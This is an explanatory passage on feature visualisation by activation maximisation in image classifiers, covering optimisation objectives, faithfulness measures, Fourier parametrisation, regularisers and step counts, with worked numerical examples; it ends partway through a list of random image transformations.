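# Feature visualisation by activation maximisation: optimisation objectives, step counts and faithfulness

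## How the images are made and what "faithful" can mean

Feature visualisation, which dates from 2009, is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, generates an image that activates it as strongly as possible, and looks at the image for clues about what that part responds to. The search that produces the image is called activation maximisation. Researchers still disagree about how much the images reveal, partly because they judge them by different standards.

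### Inside an image network

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs one number for each of its categories, such as "dog" or "bell pepper". It computes these numbers in layers, which are successive stages of arithmetic, each working on the numbers from the stage before. The smallest unit of a layer is a neuron, which multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

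Most of this research examines convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image. All the neurons that share a filter form a channel, so one channel might respond to curved edges wherever they appear. "Unit" means either a single neuron or a whole channel. The last layer gives a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

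A training algorithm runs labelled images through the network and adjusts the weights until the right class tends to get the highest score. Nobody specifies what a unit in a middle layer should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

To learn what cells in the brain respond to, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat in the 1950s while recording from its visual cortex. They found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. The equivalent for a network is to run a large collection of photographs through it and keep those that excite a unit most, called the unit's natural exemplars. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, points out that the collection may not contain the most informative images. It also notes that if the unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph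 alone does not show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. Building an image from scratch is meant to avoid both problems.

### The update loop

Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x. The task is then to find

x* = argmaxₓ a(x)

that is, the image x* for which the activation is largest. Trying every image is hopeless, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to set. But a neural network is differentiable: for any image, a computer can work out how fast the activation would rise if a given pixel value rose slightly. The list of these rates for all the pixels is the gradient, ∂a/∂x. The search follows it uphill, by the rule

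x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of each step. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off a(x).
3. Compute the gradient by working backwards from the unit to the pixels.
4. Add η times the gradient to the image.
5. Return to step 2, unless the stopping rule says otherwise.

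Activation maximisation uses nearly the same procedure as training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the network's weights, which stay fixed.

Optimisation can stop at a target activation or, as is often done in practice, after a set number of steps. Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) compared five versions of the method in *IntActEval*. They chose 250 steps after checking on one network that the activation was by then changing by less than 0.1 per cent per step.

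The optimisation problem is non-convex, so the activation can have many local maxima across the space of possible images. Gradient ascent at best reaches a local maximum near its starting image, and a fixed step count may stop it before it gets there. The procedure gives no way to tell whether another image would produce a higher activation.

The formulation and the name come from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a technical report from the Université de Montréal. They also required the image to have a fixed norm ρ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, roughly the overall strength of the image). Without this limit, a first-layer unit's activation would have no maximum. The activation, measured before the unit's nonlinearity, is a weighted sum w·x plus a constant, and doubling the image doubles w·x. With the limit,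 the best image is ρw/‖w‖, a scaled copy of the unit's filter. Deeper units have no such simple formula, so the team used gradient ascent for them.

They tried it on small networks trained on handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 pixels, or patches of natural images, at 12 by 12. After every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset, and they continued until the activation had more or less stopped rising. They ran each search from nine random starts. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a third-layer unit computes such an irregular function. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the starts no longer led to similar patterns, and they suggested that the method might have worked earlier only because the data were so simple.

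That caveat matters for today's networks, which take in far larger images. Nguyen and colleagues do report that searches from different starting noise often produce similar images. This is some reassurance, but it cannot prove that the search has found the highest possible activation.

### Three choices that often run together

The loop described above tends to produce static when run unchanged on a modern classifier. Nguyen and colleagues started from random noise and maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The resulting image strongly excites the unit and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but no human would recognise anything in it. Much of the later work on the method is aimed at fixing this problem, and descriptions of that work tend to blur three decisions that a researcher makes separately.

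The objective is the number that the search is meant to increase. It might be the activation of a neuron or channel, the overall response of a layer, a logit, or the response along a direction vector, which is a weighted combination of a layer's units treated as a single feature.

Another is the parametrisation, the set of variables that the computer adjusts to produce the image. These are usually pixel values or Fourier coefficients, which describe the image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a phase. Regularisers also belong here. They include penalties on noisy images, blurring filters, and random shifts and rotations between steps. A penalty R(x), weighted by a number λ, changes the quantity being maximised from a(x) to a(x) − λR(x), so it could also be counted as part of the objective. It fits more naturally with the parametrisation, though, because it is used to shape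 the image and is the same whichever unit the researcher picks.

The last choice is the step count.

When people speak of a "Fourier objective", they usually mean the parametrisation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that made the Fourier approach standard, explains that changing the variables alters which direction counts as steepest and how fast the search moves in each direction. This can change which peak the search reaches, but it does not move the peaks, because the search still maximises the activation of the same unit.

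This holds only while the new variables can describe every possible image. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) deliberately gives up that coverage. It fixes the strength of every frequency at its average over natural images and adjusts only the phases, so the search cannot produce most images, including many at high peaks of the objective. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) keeps the full set of coefficients and applies one recipe to convolutional networks and to a vision transformer, a newer type of network that does not rely on local filters. The recipes differ in all three respects.

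| Work | Objective | Parametrisation and regularisers | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | Activation of a hidden unit | Pixels, rescaled to a fixed norm | Until the activation barely rose |
| Olah and colleagues | Mostly single channels | Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours; random shifts, scaling and rotation | 2,560 |
| Fel and colleagues | Class logits, in the main comparison | Fourier phases only; random crops and added noise | 256 |
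| Zhu and Cangelosi | Class logits and intermediate channels | Fourier coefficients; random shifts, scaling and rotation | 1,000 |
| Gathers and colleagues | Mean activation of the last convolutional layer | Pixels; five variants, one with no regulariser | 250 |

The step counts in the last column are not comparable across recipes, because a step depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the variables being optimised. Olah and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05 and Fel and colleagues a rate of 1.0, and their optimisers and variables also differed. An image after 2,560 steps of one recipe is therefore not ten times "more optimised" than an image after 256 steps of the other. Testing the effect of extra steps requires varying the step count while keeping the other two choices fixed.

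### Three measures of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the network it explains, but nobody can check this directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on networks that process text, points out that researchers have to use proxies instead, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The same is true of images, where at least three proxies are in use.

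The simplest measure of faithfulness is the activation an image reaches. For Gathers and colleagues, a faithful visualisation "should truly maximize the activation" of its target, and the more faithful of two images is the one that activates the target more. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with sets of images instead of single ones, but they also measure faithfulness by how strongly the images activate the feature. This measure takes little compute and needs no human judge, because the score is the network's own activation.

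Under a stricter standard, a visualisation is faithful only if the network processes it along much the same path as natural images before the unit responds. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue for this standard in *Don't trust your eyes* because researchers use visualisations to explain how a network handles natural input. To test whether visualisations meet it, they compare the activations that a visualisation and real photographs of the same class produce in each layer. A score of 1 means the two are as alike as two photographs of the same class usually are, and 0 means they are no more alike than photographs of different classes.

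Faithfulness can also mean predictive power. Geirhos and colleagues reason that if a visualisation helps someone understand a unit, it should help them predict how the unit will respond to an image they have not tried yet. They distinguish three degrees of success: predicting the activation exactly, predicting it within some margin of error, or predicting only whether it will be closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. The prediction can come from a mathematical procedure, as in their proofs, or from a volunteer in an experiment.

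An invented example shows how widely these senses of "faithful" can differ. Suppose that photographs of dogs bring a classifier's "dog" logit to values between 10 and 20, and activation maximisation produces an image that brings it to 60. The image is covered in noses, eyes and fur, repeated at several sizes, with a fine grain over everything. Judged by activation alone, it is far more successful than any photograph.

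Photographs of dogs tend to activate certain units in the network's middle layers together, say one for floppy ears, one for paws and one for the outline of a four-legged body. With the synthetic image, those units stay close to zero. Its score of 60 on the "dog" logit comes mostly from other units, which the grain activates and photographs of dogs barely do, so the image fails on likeness of processing.

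Finally, an image could be called faithful if it lets someone predict the logit for new photographs. Suppose someone studies the image of repeated noses and is then shown a greyhound from behind. With no nose and very little fur visible, they guess a low logit, but the true value is 17. They also guess low for an empty pavement with a dog lead on it, but the value is 12 because leads appeared in many of the training photographs. They couldn't have predicted this from the image, which shows only one point at the top of the unit's range.

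A real photograph of a dog gives nearly the reverse pattern. It reaches an activation of at most 20, but the network processes it like other natural images. We don't know whether it would help anyone predict the greyhound or the lead, and the first two measures can't tell us.

### Plausibility is something else

The three measures do not assess an image's plausibility, which is how natural or recognisable it seems to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They are writing about systems that process language, and they note that an explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible explanation. If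 that explanation is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, since its faithfulness has legal consequences.

In feature visualisation, a plausible image of a bird would have beaks, feathers and wings that a viewer can pick out. Gathers and colleagues state that plausibility does not appear to be correlated with faithfulness, by which they mean the activation an image reaches. The bell pepper static is an extreme example, with very high activation and no plausibility. The imagined dog image is in some ways more misleading, because viewers can easily see the noses and may not look any further.

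The vocabulary varies between papers. Fel and colleagues report a "plausibility score" that measures how far a visualisation lies from photographs of its class inside the network's intermediate layers. No human judges the images, so the score is closer to a measure of likeness of processing. They also call a visualisation faithful when it depends only on the network under study, and not on a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. In this sense "faithful" describes where the image came from, so the bell pepper static would qualify.

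## What is maximised: single units, layers and direction vectors

The update loop can maximise any differentiable function of a network's activations. Two sensible choices of objective can produce very different images from the same network.

### Neurons, channels and whole layers

A convolutional layer's activations form a stack of grids, one grid per channel. Write hᵢⱼₖ(x) for the activation at row i and column j of channel k when the network receives the image x. The narrowest objective is one neuron at one position:

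a(x) = hᵢⱼₖ(x)

Each neuron takes its input from a limited patch of the image, its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. Pixels outside the patch have a gradient of zero. A picture made for a neuron in an early layer therefore shows a small pattern at one spot, and the starting noise around it remains unless a regulariser removes it.

The search can fail to start if the neuron's last operation turns negative values into zero. When the starting noise gives a value well below zero before that operation, small changes to the pixels do not change the neuron's output. Maximising the value before that operation avoids the problem.

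The channel objective takes the mean over all H × W positions of the grid:

a(x) = (1/HW) Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼₖ(x)

When the objective is a channel's mean activation, every position contributes, so the image tends to fill up with copies of the same pattern. This repetition is little evidence that the channel responds more strongly to repeated patterns, because averaging rewards repetition anyway. The mean also doesn't show where the activation is. On a 14 by 14 grid, the mean is 1 if one position has a value of 196 and the rest are zero, or if every position has a value of 1.

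Either objective yields one picture, which may show only one of several things that excite the unit. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose image looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. To look for other possibilities, they optimised several images x₁, x₂, … together and subtracted a penalty for similarity:

Σₘ a(xₘ) − μ Σₘ≠ₙ cos(Gₘ, Gₙ)

Here Gₘ is a table of how strongly each pair of channels responds together to image m, cos measures how similar two tables are, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Because the penalty pushes the images to differ, it can also add unrelated details to them.

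To study a layer as a whole, researchers can add up the squares of all its activations:

a(x) = Σᵢⱼₖ hᵢⱼₖ(x)²

DeepDream, a 2015 technique that became popular for turning ordinary photographs into hallucinatory ones, maximises the sum of a layer's squared activations. For a neuron with activation h, the derivative of h² is 2h times the derivative of h, so each neuron influences the next step in proportion to its current activation. The search therefore amplifies whatever the starting image already excites. If a cloud faintly activates some units for animal faces, the finished picture may well contain animal faces. The result depends heavily on the starting image and reveals little about any particular unit.

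### Class scores

For a network's output there are two obvious candidates, the logit of a class and its probability. Number the classes so that the target is class 1, and write z₁, z₂, … for the logits. The softmax function gives the target the probability

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

If three classes each have a logit of 2, each has a probability of one third. Raising the target's logit to 4 increases its probability to 0.79. Lowering the other two logits to 0 while the target's stays at 2 gives the same probability, even though the image contains no more evidence for the target than it did at the start.

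The target class's probability p₁ rises at the rate p₁(1 − p₁) as its logit z₁ rises, and falls at the rate p₁pⱼ as the logit of a rival class j rises. Summed over all rivals, p₁pⱼ also equals p₁(1 − p₁), so lowering every rival logit slightly increases the probability as much as raising the target logit by the same amount. An image that maximises the probability of "dog" might therefore be full of dogs, or it might mostly lack anything that resembles the other 999 classes.

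Olah and colleagues report that maximising logits gave images of better visual quality than maximising softmax probabilities, and they consider two explanations. The standard one is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is to suppress the other classes. The other is that gradient ascent works badly through the softmax function. With 1,000 equally likely classes, the derivative of a class's probability p₁ with respect to its own logit is p₁(1 − p₁), or about 0.001, so the gradient is tiny at the start.

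Maximising the logarithm of the probability should help separate the two explanations. The logarithm has the same maximum and still rewards suppressing rival classes, but its gradient with respect to z₁ is 1 − p₁, which is close to 1 when the probability is small. In the team's experience, the logarithm worked no better than the raw probability, which somewhat supports the standard explanation. However, they published no measurements of this, and visual quality is in any case a judgement of how plausible the images look.

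Maximising the logit also has a weakness, because it ignores the other classes. An image could raise the "husky" logit to 60 and the "wolf" logit to 65, and the network would then classify it as a wolf. Someone who wants to know what makes the network classify an image as a husky therefore has a reason to maximise the probability instead. Olah and colleagues think maximising the probability can be a principled choice when a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, restricts the search.

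### Why visualise a direction

Using any of these objectives means assuming that a unit, a layer or a class is the right thing to look at. Some units do not fit that assumption well. In the image classifier GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and concluded that single neurons may not be the right building blocks for understanding a network.

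The alternative is to visualise a direction vector v. A single unit is the special case where that unit has a weight of 1 and the others 0. *Visualizing Weights* notes that feature visualisation works for any such direction, though researchers mostly apply it to neurons. For example, Olah and colleagues added a unit for "black and white" to a unit for "mosaic" and got a black-and-white mosaic.

It is less clear which directions are worth visualising. According to *Feature Visualization*, Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful as single units, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that units were interpretable more often. The experience of Olah's team fell between the two, with random directions often interpretable, but less often than units.

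*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) also gives a theoretical reason to look beyond single units. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have units. If so, many features have no unit of their own, and no image of a single unit will show them cleanly.

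### Dot product, cosine similarity and their product

Let h be the list of the layer's activations for the image x. Three common scores measure how strongly h expresses the direction v.

- Dot product: h·v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ
- Cosine similarity: (h·v) / (‖h‖‖v‖)
- Their product: (h·v)² / (‖h‖‖v‖)

As before, ‖h‖ is the norm (length) of h. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between h and v. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

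A layer with two units is enough to show how much the choice matters. In this hypothetical example, v = (1, 0), so only the first unit is relevant, and three candidate images produce the activations below.

| Activations h | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 30) | 10 | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (6, 2) | 6 | 0.95 | 5.69 |

Each objective picks a different winner. The dot product selects (10, 30), cosine similarity selects (0.5, 0) and their product selects (6, 2).

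With this v, the dot product equals the first activation, so the score would be 10 whether the second unit was at 30 or 3,000. Activity at right angles to v does not affect the dot product, so the objective does not penalise it. The highest-scoring vector lies about 72 degrees from v, and most of the activity the image produces in the layer is unrelated to v.

Cosine similarity has the opposite fault. It depends only on the angle, so (0.5, 0), (0.005, 0) and (50, 0) all get the maximum score of 1. Once h points the right way, the gradient is zero and does not push the response to become any stronger, so the search can settle on an image that the layer barely responds to. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) make both criticisms in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. They support them with a geometric drawing and no measurements. The arithmetic above does not need measurements,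 but only an experiment could show how often real searches fail in these ways.

Multiplying the two scores requires an image to do reasonably well on both. If θ is the angle between h and v, the dot product equals ‖h‖‖v‖cos θ and the combined score equals ‖h‖‖v‖cos²θ, so a strong response still raises the score, but a wide angle reduces it more than it reduces the dot product. An image that produces a lot of irrelevant activity can still outscore a better-aligned one if it also produces enough relevant activity. For example, the vector (100, 100) lies 45 degrees off v and scores 70.7, while the perfectly aligned (50, 0) scores 50.

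*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which maps the activations that a million photographs produce in InceptionV1, gives a general version with an adjustable power n:

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖‖v‖)ⁿ

Setting n to 0 gives the dot product, and setting it to 1 gives the product in the table. Higher values put more weight on the angle. In the example, (6, 2) keeps its lead until n = 48, when the short but perfectly aligned (0.5, 0) overtakes it. The article describes this objective as helpful but reports no comparison with the plain dot product.

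The power n also affects the sign of the score. With n = 1 the numerator is a square, so (−6, 2) scores 5.69, the same as (6, 2), although it points almost directly away from v. The search could then produce an image of the opposite of the feature. With n = 2, (−6, 2) scores −5.4, which avoids this problem. Hamblin and colleagues chose n = 2 for this reason when they ranked photographs for an experiment with human participants.

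Angles also depend on how widely each unit's activations vary. Suppose the second unit's activations are typically ten times as large as the first's. Dividing the second activation by ten to put both units on the same scale turns (10, 30) into (10, 3) and raises the cosine similarity with v from 0.32 to 0.96. The combined score rises to 9.58, which now beats the other two candidates. Whitening does this systematically by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are no longer correlated. The activation-atlas article reports that whitening can improve the images, but says the reason is not fully understood.

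### The objectives in use

Many researchers choose directions by looking for concept vectors. A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activations that represents something people can name, such as wheels or stripes.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) extracts concept vectors without specifying the concepts in advance. It collects images that a network assigns to one class, cuts them into crops and records a layer's activations for each crop in a table. It then approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. One contains the concept vectors, and the other contains the amount of each concept in each crop. For the class "chain saw", the vectors seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

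To picture a concept w, they maximise

a(x) = (h·w)² / (‖h‖‖w‖) − R(x)

where R(x) stands for the regularisers. This is the product with n = 1, but the sign problem does not arise here, because neither the activations nor the concept vectors contain negative numbers and h·w can never fall below zero. The team set the finished images beside the crops that contained most of each concept and judged that they matched. That is a visual check on the concepts, and it leaves open whether the dot product alone would have produced equally good images.

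Hamblin and colleagues use the product to study how networks keep a feature from activating when it should not. They start from a photograph and calculate how much each unit in an earlier layer contributes to the feature. They then use the list of contributions as the direction v and generate an image for it.

Since the image targets an earlier layer, it might not affect the feature at all. The paper tested this on 20 random units in five layers of InceptionV1, using ten photographs for each unit, and recorded the feature's activation during optimisation. The activation moved in the intended direction, which is evidence that the objective works. The paper did not test the dot product or cosine similarity separately for comparison, so the results cannot show that their product works better than either alone.

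In *Probing the Probes*, the concept vectors come from labelled photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took 50 photographs that contain a concept and 50 that do not, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart from the activations in a late layer of ResNet50, another convolutional network. The probe's weights are the concept vector. All 148 concepts could be separated perfectly on the training photographs, which means that the weights can grow without limit and their overall size has no meaning. The team therefore rescaled v to length 1 and maximised

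a(x) = (h·v) / ‖h‖

Dividing the dot product of h and v by ‖h‖ gives their cosine similarity when v has length 1. Rescaling v doesn't change which image scores highest under any of the three objectives, because it either multiplies every score by the same factor or leaves the scores unchanged. Dividing by ‖h‖ can change which image scores highest, but the paper does not compare the results with those from the plain dot product. Because h includes every channel at every position in the layer, background activity anywhere in the image increases ‖h‖ and lowers the score unless v gives that activity a positive weight. The team also needed the usual random transformations to keep noise out of the image.

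The team's measurements concern the choice of v, which may matter more than the choice of formula. For each concept, they collected photographs that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it. They then trained a second probe to pick out these mistakes, without showing it any true examples of the concept. On new photographs, the ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time on average and the deliberately misaligned ones 74 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The two probes' vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

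Activation maximisation made the overlap visible. The image for the ordinary "car" vector appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road, and both became far less prominent when the team removed the component that this vector shared with the misaligned one. An image can therefore match v perfectly even when v partly represents the surroundings of cars. No optimisation objective can correct for that, although the image may help someone notice it.

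A sparse autoencoder finds directions without any labels. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a list of numbers, called latents, most of them close to zero, and to rebuild the original activations from that list. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained one on the 512 activations near the end of ResNet-18 and visualised individual latents with the objective

φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

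where φ(x) is the value of the latent. The first penalty discourages extreme pixel values. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages noise.

Flovik's autoencoder calculates each latent as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, φ = h·w + b. The constant does not affect which image maximises φ, so the objective is equivalent to the dot product h·w, which is unaffected by activity at right angles to w. The latents can also be negative, and Flovik treats strong values of either sign as meaningful. Maximising φ shows only what produces strong positive values, and strong negative values would need a separate search that minimises φ.

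The published example is a latent for golf balls. The image develops from noise through circular shapes into something with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. It is a single picture chosen to illustrate a method, with no image from another objective for comparison. Flovik has firmer evidence that the latents matter to the network. Weakening the connections tied to a "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other classes largely intact. This supports the choice of direction but does not show whether the image represents that direction well.

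### Scores without a common scale

Cosine similarities and probabilities cannot exceed 1. Logits and dot products have no fixed upper limit, and a sum of squares over a whole layer can reach the millions simply because the layer has many neurons. An image's score of 0.95 under one objective therefore cannot be compared with another's score of 10 under a different one. Even two dot products may not be comparable, since doubling the direction vector v doubles the score of every image.

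Researchers can make the scores for one direction more meaningful by relating them to ordinary photographs. Hamblin and colleagues, for example, plot activations in standard deviations of the unit in question, which makes it easier to see whether a value is extreme for that unit. This scaling does not settle which objective is best. To compare an image made with the dot product and one made with cosine similarity, researchers have to score both with the same formula. If that formula is the dot product, the first image has an advantage because it was optimised for that score. A fair comparison needs a measure that neither image was optimised for, such as predictive power.

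## Searching over pixels or over Fourier coefficients

Two searches with the same objective on the same network can produce static in one case and a recognisable picture in the other. The result depends on which variables each search adjusts and which penalties and random changes it applies.

### Where the noise comes from

A search over pixel values adds the gradient to the image at every step, so noise in the gradient builds up. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the learning rate does not remove this noise.

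Much of the noise comes from how networks shrink their grids of activations between layers. Some use strided convolutions, which move the filter two positions at a time instead of one. Others use pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its maximum or average. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a 16-by-16-pixel image, in which every pixel equals 1, and a two-by-two filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. With a stride of two, the filter covers the image in separate blocks, so each pixel meets only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 at three pixels of every block and −1 at the fourth. Gradient ascent would add this repeating pattern to any image, because the gradient in this example does not depend on the image.

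Max pooling also treats neighbouring pixels unequally, because it passes the gradient back only to the position that held the maximum. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) followed the gradient through the layers of a ResNet50 and found that its share of fine detail jumped at each max-pooling operation. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max pooling with average pooling made a clear difference. Some of the noise therefore comes from the network's architecture rather than from what it learned.

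Some of this noise may still be meaningful, since the bell pepper static does excite the bell pepper unit. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) presents a theorem that links noise in the gradient to the network's reliance on fine detail, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. A method that suppresses the noise may therefore also hide something the network uses.

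### Frequency, magnitude and phase

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each pattern has a spatial frequency f, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Fine detail consists of the patterns with high f. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern with f = 1 has one light band and one dark band, while a pattern with f = 112 alternates between light and dark from each pixel to the next.

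Along a single row of N pixels, a pattern has the form

r cos(2πfn/N + φ)

where n is the position in the row. The magnitude r sets how strong the stripes are, and the phase φ sets where they lie. A single complex number, the Fourier coefficient X(f), stores both. A full image has one coefficient for each combination of horizontal and vertical frequency, and the inverse transform turns the coefficients back into exactly the same pixels.

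Phase strongly affects what an image looks like. A single white dot on a black background has the same magnitude at every non-zero frequency. Keeping those magnitudes but scrambling the phases turns the dot into static that covers the whole picture. In photographs, by contrast, the magnitudes fall as the frequency f rises, very roughly in proportion to 1/f.

### What the scaling does

The Fourier parametrisation in *Feature Visualization* builds this decline into the search. The computer adjusts a variable z(f) for each frequency and multiplies it by a fixed factor s(f), which is smaller at higher frequencies:

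X(f) = s(f) · z(f)

G(f) is the Fourier transform of the pixel-space gradient at frequency f. A step of pixel ascent changes the image's coefficient X(f) by ηG(f). A step on z works as follows, ignoring constants that depend on how the transform is defined.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z(f) is s(f)G(f).
2. The step therefore adds ηs(f)G(f) to z(f).
3. The image contains z(f) multiplied by s(f), so its coefficient changes by ηs(f)²G(f).

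The factor s(f) scales each update twice, once when the gradient is backpropagated to z and once when z is converted to an image. If s(f) = 1/f and the gradient has the same magnitude G at frequencies 1 and 16, the image's coefficient changes by ηG at frequency 1 and by ηG/256 at frequency 16.

If s(f) is 1 everywhere, the change is ηG(f), the same as in pixel ascent. Switching to Fourier coefficients therefore changes plain gradient ascent only if the coefficients are also scaled.

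Most recipes use Adam, an optimiser that divides each variable's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. On the first step, every z(f) therefore changes by about the same amount, however strong its gradient. This leaves only the second factor of s(f), so the ratio falls to about 16 to 1. On later steps, the ratio depends on the history of each gradient. A variable whose gradient keeps pointing the same way continues to take nearly full-size steps, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign takes smaller steps.

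Software libraries use different scaling exponents. Lucent, a PyTorch version of the code behind *Feature Visualization*, uses 1 by default, as in the example. *Horama*, serre-lab's library for feature visualisation experiments, uses 1.5, with a warning that this setting significantly affects the picture. Under plain gradient ascent, raising the exponent from 1 to 1.5 increases the ratio between frequencies 1 and 16 from 256 to 4,096.

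Lucent also passes the result through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so that every pixel has a valid colour. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) uses the same combination of scaling and sigmoid to look for signs of a hidden class in a classifier. With the sigmoid, the derivation applies to the image before the sigmoid is applied. Pixels close to black or white change more slowly than mid-grey ones, because the sigmoid is flatter near 0 and 1.

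### The same maxima, but a different image

If s(f) is never zero, every image corresponds to exactly one set of z values, so searching over z leaves the maxima unchanged but alters how quickly the search approaches them.

Take an invented activation that depends on only two coefficients, u at frequency 1 and v at frequency 16:

a = −½(u − 1)² − ½(v − 1)²

It has a single maximum, at u = v = 1. Starting both searches from zero with plain gradient ascent and a learning rate of 0.1 gives these values:

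| Steps | u in both searches | v in the pixel search | v in the Fourier search, s = 1/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.004 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2,560 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 25,600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The activation depends on v exactly as much as on u, but after 256 steps the Fourier search still gives a smooth picture because it has not run long enough for fine detail to appear. The number of steps needed depends on the scaling. Someone who stopped at 256 steps might wrongly conclude that the unit hardly responds to fine detail.

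When the activation has several peaks, the coarse patterns that grow first can also lead the Fourier search to a different peak from the one the pixel search reaches. More steps would then not make the two images converge.

*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the Fourier parametrisation mainly speeds up the search or mainly steers it to different peaks. Olah and colleagues report that ordinary gradient ascent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it may just be slow. They also report that the Fourier search seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with all other regularisers turned off. Either effect could explain that reduction, since v also stays low for a long time in the table, where there is only one peak.

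### Penalties on fine detail

A penalty, unlike a change of variables, moves the maxima. For an image H pixels high and W wide, a common form of the total-variation penalty is

R(x) = (1/HW) Σᵢⱼ (|xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢⱼ|)

Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. A blur multiplies each coefficient by a number that gets smaller as frequency rises. This amounts to subtracting a penalty ½c(f)|X(f)|² from the objective, where c(f) increases with frequency. In the example with two coefficients, a penalty of ½v² moves the best value of v from 1 to 0.5, and taking more steps will not return v to 1. Both methods also weaken real edges, which contain high frequencies too. A bilateral filter smooths the image but largely preserves its edges.

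In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) filter the gradient rather than the image, dividing each frequency component by its frequency f before the update. Like the scaled parametrisation, this keeps the maxima in place, but it applies the factor only once. With plain gradient ascent, the scaling at frequency 1 would be 16 times that at frequency 16.

They applied the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and searched over its compressed internal version of an image. Of the six channels they tested, they judged the filtered result better for four, worse for one, where the picture looked washed out, and neither clearly better nor worse for the last. A mild total-variation penalty improved the pictures for single channels but not for features from a sparse autoencoder. The starting image mattered even more. Every search they started from random noise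 ended in noise, so they started instead from an image the model had generated with the target feature artificially strengthened. These are judgements by eye, from one layer of one model, but they give some reason to doubt that one set of regularisers suits every target.

### Random shifts, rotations and crops

Most recipes also transform the image at random before each step. If τ stands for a random transformation, the search now maximises the average

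E[a(τ(x))]

over all the transformations it might draw. It never computes this average in full. Each step draws one transformation, or a few, and uses the resulting gradient as an estimate.

For *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues combined several transformations at every step:

- padding the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges;
- shifting it by up to 16 pixels, which they call jittering;
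- scaling it by up to 5 per cent in either direction;
- rotating it by up to 5 degrees in either direction;
- shifting it again by up to 8 pixels and cropping off the padding.

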